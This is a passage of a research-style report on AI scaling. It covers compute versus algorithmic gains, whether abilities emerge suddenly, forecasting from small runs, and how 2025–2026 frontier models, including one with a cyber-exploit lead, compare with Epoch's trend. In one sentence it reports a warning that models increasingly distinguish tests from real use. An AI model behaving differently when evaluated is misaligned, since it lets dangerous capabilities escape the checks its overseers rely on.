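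The high share for the best models looks doubtful because it depends on an almost 5,000-fold increase in compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed around $4 \times 10^{27}$, about three times Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. Mertens and colleagues also found that shared improvements in methods made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.4 times a year. If compute for the largest runs grew by the usual factor of 4.5 a year, that growth would account for about 55% of the combined gain, which is much closer to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

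Later estimates put more weight on methods. In Epoch AI's article on software progress, Anson Ho guesses that better algorithms and data now reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the research group MIRI, finds a higher factor, 16 to 60 per year, for matching a capability that another model has already reached. A reader objects in a comment that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their abilities and so were easy to match with less.

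The share of a million-GPU run's gain that comes from compute depends heavily on the estimated rate at which methods improve. Training compute normally takes 16 to 19 months to grow ninefold. Over that time, methods would contribute a further factor of about 5 if they improve threefold a year, or almost 30 if they improve tenfold a year. At the higher rate, better methods would account for most of the resulting model's improvement.

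Compute and methods may also be harder to separate than these estimates assume, because some methods work better at larger scale. Ho cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If newer methods behave similarly, a large run could gain more than the Llama models suggest. But the experiment used very small runs, and the newest of the three Llama generations gained the least from additional compute.

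If Ho and colleagues' average is right, a company that increased its training compute tenfold in one year would have only 2.2 times as much as the usual growth would give it. The extra compute would be worth about three months of progress, which is within the normal scatter of new models. To get five months ahead through compute alone, the company would need nearly four times as much as the trend predicts, or almost 18 times as much as the year before.

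## Whether individual abilities appear suddenly

Ho and colleagues expect ten times more compute to yield eight months of progress, averaged over many abilities. A company or government may care more about a single ability, such as finding security flaws. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how often single abilities improve suddenly and what a sudden jump in a test score means.

### Abilities that small models lacked

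The dispute began when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called such abilities emergent. Extrapolating from the small models' results would have predicted that the large models would fail too.

| Ability | Model that showed it | Training compute (FLOP) |
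| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering trick questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

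Researchers can misread why a model fails a task. On the Word in Context benchmark, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without significant changes to either, using roughly eight times the compute.

The tested models were far apart in size. The two PaLM models on either side of the Word in Context threshold differed about tenfold in compute, so "sudden" here means that the improvement came somewhere within that tenfold increase. The thresholds can also change. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower them, and Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model did beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

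The largest model in the table used about 1/3,400 as much compute as the million-GPU run. Frontier models passed all these thresholds years ago, so the question for a new run is whether harder tasks also have thresholds.

### What all-or-nothing scoring does

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most apparent leaps in ability come from how tests are scored. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. According to Hong and Hong's *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the curves became smooth when Schaeffer's team redrew them with scores that give partial credit. Schaeffer's team accepted that some leaps could still be real.

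The effect is easy to reproduce. If a task has $n$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

$$P = p^{\,n}.$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. This large rise in task success comes from an undramatic change in the model, which now makes one mistake in a hundred steps instead of one in ten.

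How sudden this looks depends on how fast performance on each step improves. Mertens and colleagues found that using ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. The table shows the results if the same factor applies to every step.

| Increase in compute | Success per step | 20-step task | 100-step task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.00% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 10 times | 95.19% | 37% | 0.7% |
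| 100 times | 97.76% | 64% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 98.97% | 81% | 35% |
| 10,000 times | 99.53% | 91% | 62% |

Someone who tested the first two models on the 100-step task would see almost no success and would be surprised by the later results. Even so, no tenfold increase adds more than 27 percentage points. All-or-nothing scoring can hide early progress and make the later rise steeper, but under these assumptions one larger run doesn't take a model from failure to reliability. Accuracy on each step of a particular task could improve faster than this, especially if the developer also has better data. The calculation also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, but a model that checks its work can repair some of its mistakes, and an early misunderstanding can ruin every later step.

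Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six of their emergent tasks, small models were already assigning higher probability to the correct answers while their scores remained near chance. Finer scoring would have revealed that progress, but researchers couldn't have used it to predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise. Wei and colleagues also noted that emergence occurs on many classification tasks, where answers have no intermediate steps that could earn partial credit.

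A sharp curve on a test is therefore weak evidence of a sharp change inside the model, but the curve still matters in practice. A customer who needs all 20 steps of a job done has little use for a system that finishes one job in eight, but may rely on one that finishes four in five. The same is true of an attacker who needs a complete chain of exploits. For both, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure, and partial credit is mainly useful as a warning that this score may soon rise.

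### Thresholds that survive finer scoring

Some thresholds remain even when tests give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared each model's loss with its results on 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

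On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were two sets of exam questions (MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval) and two versions of a set of maths word problems, each in a different language.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change by any small amount. That probability also began to rise only near the threshold. The Brier score, another continuous measure, adds up the squared errors of all the probabilities. It improved earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without getting more questions right, by becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

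Past the threshold, scores rose gradually as the loss fell. In these experiments, improvement therefore started sharply, but the models did not master the tasks all at once. A developer who had seen only the flat scores before the threshold would still have had no way to know that they were about to rise.

### Abrupt changes inside a model

Stronger evidence for real transitions comes from watching a single model during training. Language models contain many attention heads, small components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on to predict the next one. Some, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. After A B C A B, an induction head finds the earlier A B and raises the probability of C.

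*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes how Olsson and colleagues traced the origin of induction heads. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses earlier text. In the models they studied, this measure improved sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as the induction heads formed. The overall loss curve had only a small bump.

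Timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form. One-layer models, which normally never learn to use context in this way, then learned to, and deeper models went through the transition earlier.

A better-known example of sudden learning is grokking. In the classic experiments, a small network trains on part of a table of sums in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. It soon memorises every training example but does no better than chance on the sums it hasn't seen. After many more passes over the same examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply.

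Researchers examined the internals of such networks and found that the mechanism for real addition had grown gradually during the long plateau. Performance jumped when the network came to rely on this mechanism and lost what it had memorised. A network's behaviour can therefore change suddenly even when the mechanism behind it developed gradually.

Grokking differs from the other cases because the training loss is already low when the leap happens. When induction heads form, by contrast, the training loss falls. Grokking also depends on conditions unlike those of pretraining, including a tiny dataset and many passes over it. Nobody has shown that its numerical patterns carry over to large language models, so it is poor evidence about what a million-GPU run would do. Du and colleagues suggest a weaker connection to pretraining, in which a model may already have fitted some patterns, such as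 addition, while it still has much to learn from the rest of the text.

### The role of chance

Most studies of emergence train only one model at each size, so chance differences between training runs can look like effects of scale. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

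At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models mostly succeeding and others mostly failing. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of models that succeeded and the average score both rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model per size could have found either a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on the random seeds.

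Zhao and colleagues still found two separate clusters of results when they used a continuous score that gives partial credit, the loss on the worst-predicted digit of each answer. Models also had to reach a minimum size to succeed. Those with a single layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were, and the first successes came abruptly at three layers. Most models succeeded only at sizes above this minimum.

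Zhao and colleagues found something similar in real language models, using Qwen2.5. They erased the last attention layer and the output layer, then retrained each model with 80 different seeds on news text mixed with exam questions. With 10% exam questions, the 500-million-parameter models split into a group that learned the multiple-choice format and another that never did. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models learned it from the same mixture. These experiments only imitate independent training runs, since most of each model was already trained.

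### Sparse attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what changes inside a model. The study used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 checkpoints during each run. It covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

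Each test consisted of one text with one correct next token:

- copying the end of a string of numbers that had appeared once before
- finishing a word that had appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence receives something

Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present once the correct token became the model's most likely prediction. Because this is a threshold score, they also tracked a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token. That probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of the run, checkpoints were 1,000 steps (0.7% of training) apart.

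Models of the same size, trained in the same way except for the random seed, could learn to copy at quite different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned, but all ten with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models also learned earlier on average. Scale seems to make models more likely to learn to copy, and to learn sooner, without any particular size at which the ability suddenly appears.

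To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint before the change with the first one after it. They ran the same text through both and recorded each attention head's pattern, meaning how strongly the head draws on each earlier token. Then they inserted one head's later pattern into the earlier model, without changing its parameters, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. They repeated this for every head. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the missing performance.

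The earlier model could therefore already do most of what the task required, but it could not attend to the right positions in the text. Copying required two attention heads, one that attends to the previous token and another that finds the matching token earlier in the text.

One reason for caution is that choosing the 16 heads that help most on a text and then testing them on the same text makes a good result more likely. A comparison across several copying texts is somewhat reassuring, because the most effective heads overlapped almost five times as much as chance would predict, though in one of the seven models compared the overlap was barely above chance. Another reason for caution is that a rise in probability can look abrupt when the rise in its logarithm doesn't. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is invisible on a linear chart, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 1% to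 100%.

On the study's artificial tasks, the training loss itself fell in steps, which answers this second doubt. In one task, a small transformer was given 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which depended on three of the first 16. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped. At the drop the team examined, two attention heads had just learned to attend to the three bits that determine one of the outputs. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the correct bits from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

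Longer inputs made the patterns harder to find. In another task, each cell in a row depended on the three nearest cells in the previous row. Models learned this easily with short rows but made no progress in 10,000 steps with rows of 512 cells. When their attention was steered in the right direction, the initial plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any row length.

All the language models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Abilities also emerged at different times for different examples of the same task, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually than the curves for single texts. It is still unknown whether skills such as planning a long project depend on similar bottlenecks.

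Hong and Hong looked for transitions in a still smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, which learned to write Shakespeare-like text letter by letter. They tracked the length, variety and correctness of its words and found a point early in training when it began writing real words instead of fragments. The ordinary loss curves showed nothing unusual. This is weaker evidence than the work on attention patterns, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the same all-or-nothing effect could produce much of the change.

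*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a different kind of instability, in which models switched back and forth between ways of generalising during pretraining. The switches appeared in probabilities as well as in right-or-wrong scores, but the same models' results on ten common test sets were stable. Standard benchmarks can therefore miss changes in how a model behaves, and some abrupt changes don't last.

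### Why the average stays smooth

Many abrupt changes can add up to a smooth curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the quantisation model of Michaud and colleagues, in which a network learns many separate skills, each more or less suddenly. Some skills are needed far more often than others in the training text, and the network tends to learn the common ones first.

Suppose the $k$-th most common skill matters for a share of the text proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. After a model has learned the first $n$ skills, the error that remains is proportional to

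$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+a)} \approx \frac{n^{-a}}{a}.$$

This is a smooth curve of the same shape as the measured scaling laws, even though the model learned each skill in a single step. With $a = 0.35$, learning ten times as many skills removes 55% of the remaining error. Each later skill is rare and barely affects the total error, so a developer can't tell from a smooth loss curve whether the model has just acquired a dangerous one.

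A benchmark average behaves in much the same way. Imagine 1,000 abilities that today's models lack, each with a 10% chance of appearing in a run with ten times more compute. If they appear independently, the run should produce about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Nobody can tell in advance which ones will appear, but the total will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. A total of 300 would be 21 standard deviations above the mean, which is practically impossible.

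Now suppose the same abilities come in ten groups of 100, and each group depends on one missing mechanism. The expected gain is still 100 abilities, but the chance of gaining 300 or more rises to 7%, and the chance of gaining none is 35%. Many abilities can appear in one run only if they have a common cause.

Many different tasks would have to depend on that cause, and the previous generation of models would have to lack it almost entirely, because even a weak version would already have started to raise their scores. The new model would also have to acquire it within the ninefold increase in compute from the largest models of early 2026 to a million-GPU run.

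A single change in a model can improve several abilities at once. Induction heads, for example, help with any text that repeats itself, and their formation improved the use of context in general, but it made only a small bump in the total loss. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores on all four tests began to improve at the same loss. This is partly explained by the overlap between the tests, since two used the same maths problems in different languages and the other two were both multiple-choice exams. Zhao and colleagues' results with Qwen suggest that models can learn the multiple-choice format abruptly, as a separate step. But there is no similarly simple explanation for why the maths problems, which were not multiple-choice, had the same threshold as the exams.

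If a model becomes more reliable at every step, its success rates on all 100-step tasks rise at about the same time, even when the tasks have nothing else in common. This seems more likely than a new internal mechanism to cause a broad leap in useful work, and developers can anticipate it by measuring errors per step. Claims that a model could cross a general threshold of intelligence require a stronger common cause than better reliability at each step.

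### How well small runs predict large ones

Bengio and colleagues find in the *International AI Safety Report* that overall performance has improved steadily with scale, but that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much a developer can know before a large run.

Loss is the easiest thing to predict. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. The prediction was accurate, but only after they had tuned settings such as the learning rate very thoroughly. With 16 combinations of settings per model size, they couldn't estimate the law reliably. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it took 256 to make it accurate.

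The law was reliable for about one order of magnitude beyond the data. Further out, fits to different samples of the same experiments gave very different answers, because small errors in the estimated irreducible loss mattered more. A run on a million GPUs is only about nine times as large as its predecessors, so a company with good records of its earlier runs should be able to predict the loss fairly well. The company can't afford 256 large runs, but larger models are less sensitive to their settings.

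Predicting abilities from loss is harder. Models with equal loss have similar abilities only if they trained on the same data, and a million-GPU run may need more repeated or synthetic text than earlier runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that small runs are of limited use for predicting the effect of such changes in data.

Even with the same data, scores on many individual tasks change irregularly with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved predictably as loss fell. On the other 61%, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Sudden jumps were only one of these five patterns, so they account for only part of the 61%.

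Small differences in the test could change the result. Performance on Commonsense QA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that used fewer answer options. Measuring the loss on a different text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. In some cases, a trend appeared only when a wider range of models was included.

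More flexible prediction methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on checkpoints from many open models to predict how accuracy tends to develop. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. However, an average can conceal a rare large error. Failing to predict a jump of 50 percentage points on one task would add less than 0.8 points to the average. The method also uses the model's accuracy from earlier in training, which a developer doesn't have before a run begins.

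Researchers can anticipate an emergent ability more directly by training smaller models on the task itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models with varying amounts of task data, and that more data made the ability appear in weaker models. The team used the size of this shift to estimate how capable a model must be to show the ability without fine-tuning. They could then predict whether the ability would have emerged in models with up to four times the compute. A fourfold increase is about one year of normal growth in the largest runs, but less than half the step to a million GPUs.

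Post-training also makes a model's abilities harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training often brings out abilities a model already had, so models with similar training compute can perform very differently. A forecast of what pretraining will produce can therefore fail to predict what the finished model can do.

### What testing during training can show

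A developer can test the model during training as well as forecast its abilities. In a 100-day run, daily tests would check the model after every 1% of training. An ability that appeared as abruptly as those in the Pythia models would show up in the tests within about a day, possibly weeks before the run ended and well before the company released the model. Testing a checkpoint takes little compute compared with the run.

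Most sudden changes in individual abilities don't show up in the total loss, so developers need separate tests for the abilities they worry about, preferably tests that give partial credit. They can also look for changes they didn't anticipate by grouping training examples whose loss fell at the same time. Researchers have used this method to find concepts that a model learned abruptly without any visible change in the total loss.

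Signs inside the model might give even earlier warning. In one type of language model, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure formed before the model improved on a grammar test. In another experiment, the mechanism for recalling facts developed during a performance plateau, before a rapid improvement. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers first worked out the finished mechanism and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints, which is much easier than recognising an unknown one in advance.

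The survey also outlines how a company could act on such tests. The company would set limits for certain abilities before the run, test each checkpoint against them, and change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint if the model crossed a limit. No published system does all of this at large scale.

A low score on a checkpoint can be falsely reassuring because the model hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. Developers may need to fine-tune a copy to find out what it can do. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

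## What the largest training runs have produced so far

Each training run much larger than those before it is a small test of whether scale produces sudden jumps in capability. The tests are imperfect because developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, and they change their data and methods along with the size of the run. Still, a decisive jump should put a model well above the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

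The scores in the table are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, except those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch published in September and November 2026. The last column gives the distance from Epoch's trend of 14 points a year.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis for the figure | Gain in index points | Distance from trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Under 10²⁷ | Inferred from what other companies had managed | 8.3 over GPT-4o | 6.2 below |
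| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate | 7.8 over Grok 3 | 2.0 below |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Less pretraining than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's estimate | 12.4 over GPT-4.5 | On trend |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Nesov's guess for the related Mythos 5 | 4.8 over Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 above |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 9 × 10²⁶ | Reported chip count, assumed duration and utilisation | 4 over GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6 above |
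| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Unknown | None | 5 over GPT-6 Astra | 6 above |

None of the compute figures comes from a developer, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two.

### The break in 2024

The clearest break in the record came from a change of method. Epoch AI first looked for a break in data up to December 2025 by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores. The fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards. However, the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later slope could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on resampled data, a single straight line still did better about one time in five on the stricter of two statistical tests.

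April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. The method may explain the early date. It fits two lines that must meet, so if scores jumped in September, the lines could only approximate the jump by bending earlier.

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later scores. On three of its four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The three measures mostly cover maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other work may have accelerated less.

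In the September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 on the day o1-mini came out, and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. Non-reasoning models were improving by about 6 points a year, so this one-off gain of 4.7 points equaled nearly nine months of earlier progress. The gain came with a small model, and no single large run has produced as big a jump since.

Nobody could have been sure of the break from o1-mini alone, because its score of 136.6 was still below 137.7, the top of the 90% prediction interval around the old trend. The break became clear only as later models kept to the steeper line. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a new record, and all of them are within 2.2 points of the line, or about two months of progress. They are this close partly because Epoch fitted the line to them, but a large jump from any run would still stand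 out, and none does.

### Three runs from 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a large pretraining run. According to a later 2025 article in Transformer, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI was the only company that some observers thought might have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and other estimates for xAI were closer to 10²⁶. GPT-4.5 therefore probably used less than 10²⁷ FLOP, which is less than 50 times the training compute of GPT-4.

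Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. But it scored 137.6 on the general index, 3.3 points above that Claude model and 8.3 above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ho and colleagues found an average gain of about 9 points for ten times more compute, so GPT-4.5's improvement may be roughly what a run of its size should produce. This is hard to check because outsiders don't know how much larger the run was than the one behind GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was about 2 points, or four months, ahead of the trend for non-reasoning models.

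GPT-4.5's problem was competition from reasoning models. DeepSeek released V3, which scored 133.1, in December 2024. In January 2025, less than a month later, it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which scored 139.7, 2 points above GPT-4.5. The RL behind this 6.6-point gain used a small fraction of the pretraining compute. For OpenAI in early 2025, teaching a model to reason took far less compute than gaining the same points through a larger pretraining run.

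GPT-5 followed that path. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute than for GPT-4.5. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. Five months after GPT-4.5, GPT-5 still scored 12.4 points higher and was almost exactly on the trend for reasoning models.

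xAI's Grok 4 is the best example from 2025 of a company spending heavily on one model. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1.4 times its estimate for Grok 3. The Grok 4 estimate is based on a launch slide, which suggested that xAI had reused Grok 3's pretraining and used as much compute again for RL. Epoch thought this figure for RL might be too high, so it took the middle of a range in which RL used 10% to 100% as much compute as pretraining.

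By Ho and colleagues' average, 1.4 times more compute adds little more than 1 point. Grok 4 gained 7.8 points, so most of the improvement must have come from where xAI used the compute and from better methods. Its score of 146.9 was still slightly below that of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to brute-force its way to a result. Refits between December 2025 and September 2026 moved the scores of GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 by only about half a point each.

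### Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic tracked its own models on a private version of Epoch's index. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's data and Epoch's share only a few models and tests, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly.

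Until then, Anthropic's models had followed a fairly straight line. In April 2026 the company fitted the line through Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, so its lead was

$$\frac{5.8}{13.6} \approx 0.43\ \text{years} \approx 5.1\ \text{months}.$$

Anthropic had also measured the change by splitting the record at one of its earlier models, fitting a line to each side, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. With the split at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the split at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

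The two ratios differ widely, but multiplying each by the time it covers gives similar amounts of progress. The ratio of 4.28 covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, while the ratio of 1.86 covers more than four months.

| Method | Time covered | Progress at the earlier rate | Lead over the old trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance above the line | 2.0 months | 7.1 months | 5.1 months |
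| Split at Opus 4.5 | 4.4 months | 8.2 months | 3.8 months |
| Split at Opus 4.6 | 2.0 months | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |

The same data can support both "five months ahead" and "eight months of progress in two", partly because the first phrase leaves out the two months of progress that would have happened anyway. Adding them turns a five-month lead into seven months of progress in two. The rest of the difference comes from the fit. A slope of 67.4 points a year implies a gain of 11 points in two months, but the two models are only about 8 points apart on Anthropic's chart. The lead of about five months is more trustworthy than the slope, because few models follow the split and a slight change in where the second line begins has a large effect on its slope.

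Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index as it would have looked at each earlier release. It still warned of large error bars. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few hard ones determined the score. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make the model's lead look larger or smaller.

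Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old line on the same index, within the normal error. Mythos Preview therefore did not mark a faster pace for all of Anthropic's models. The ratios of 1.86 and 4.28 don't reflect this return to the old line, because the slope calculation uses only record scores and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview.

### The same model family on Epoch's index

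Epoch's September 2026 data don't include Mythos Preview but do include Claude Fable 5, a related model that Anthropic released to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 scored 162.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April, scored 161.7. The two models' 90% intervals overlap almost completely, and Fable 5 was only half a point above the trend.

Most of the apparent conflict with Anthropic's result comes from a difference in baselines. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below that trend and Opus 4.8 was 3.8 points below it, and Fable 5 made up the difference.

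On Epoch's index, a straight line from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.8 in May 2026 rises by 14.5 points a year. Fable 5 is 4.3 points above that line, a lead of three and a half months. Mythos Preview was five months ahead of Anthropic's own line in April, and two more months of normal progress would have cut that lead to about three months by June. The two indexes therefore give fairly similar evidence that the new family was a jump for Anthropic, but neither shows any sign of a jump for the industry.

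Mythos Preview was available in April, two months before Fable 5. If it was already as capable then as Fable 5 was in June, it would have been 3 points above the industry trend, or about two and a half months ahead, and still inside the 90% prediction interval. That assumption is generous because the June models were somewhat better, at least on cybersecurity tests.

### A larger lead in cybersecurity

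Mythos Preview was further ahead in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known software flaw. Many count only complete successes, which can make gradual progress look sudden. But ExploitBench, which also showed a large gain, gives partial credit for each of 16 stages leading up to running any code the attacker chooses. The jump in exploit writing is therefore probably not just an effect of scoring.

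A comparison based only on CyberGym could easily have missed a jump in capability. The benchmark asks models to crash programs that contain 1,507 known flaws. Epoch considers it essentially saturated, partly because some of the descriptions are too vague for a model to find the right flaw. A model near the maximum score will look close to the trend however good it is. Some testers also added to the confusion by using an early version of Mythos Preview that was only about as good as GPT-5.5.

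The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 262% above their 2025 average. Much of the increase may reflect more searching, because Anthropic had given companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in that code and raised four false alarms.

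### Why Mythos Preview was ahead

Size is the most likely reason for much of the lead. Leaked information reportedly described a new tier of Claude models, larger than Opus. If Nesov's guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos 5 is about right, the run was close to the size expected of the industry's largest models in 2026, and Anthropic caught up in scale and score at the same time. Its budget was growing fast enough to support a run of that size. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its recent growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

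If compute alone explained the 4.3-point gap between Fable 5 and the line through the Opus models, Anthropic would have needed roughly three times as much compute as that line implied, based on Ho and colleagues' average. A step up to a larger tier could easily involve that much.

The later Opus models also fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 161.6, less than a point below Fable 5 but 2.1 points below the industry trend at the time. Opus 4.6 was below the trend by almost the same amount in February. The smaller tier kept improving while staying slightly below the trend, and took about six weeks to get close to Fable 5's score.

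Anthropic credits better methods for the gain. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that human research had produced the gains it could identify, without significant help from AI. It has shared details of the advance only with outside reviewers, so the public can't judge how much of the gain the methods explain. If the new methods worked equally well in models of any size, Opus 4.7 should also have benefited, unless Anthropic trained it before the methods were ready. Methods that work better in larger models would also fit the data, but then the effects of size and methods couldn't be separated.

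The choice of benchmarks probably explains less. Anthropic's internal tests may favour skills that the company trains for, but Fable 5 also scores well above the Opus line on Epoch's tests, which are mostly different.

The jump looks large partly because of release timing. Companies decide when to announce a model, and each month of delay reduces its lead over the earlier trend by a month. If Anthropic had waited until June to announce Mythos Preview, the same model would have been three months ahead of the company's earlier trend, and a slope ratio for the period since Opus 4.6 would have been much lower.

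### GPT-6 Astra and the models from SpaceXAI

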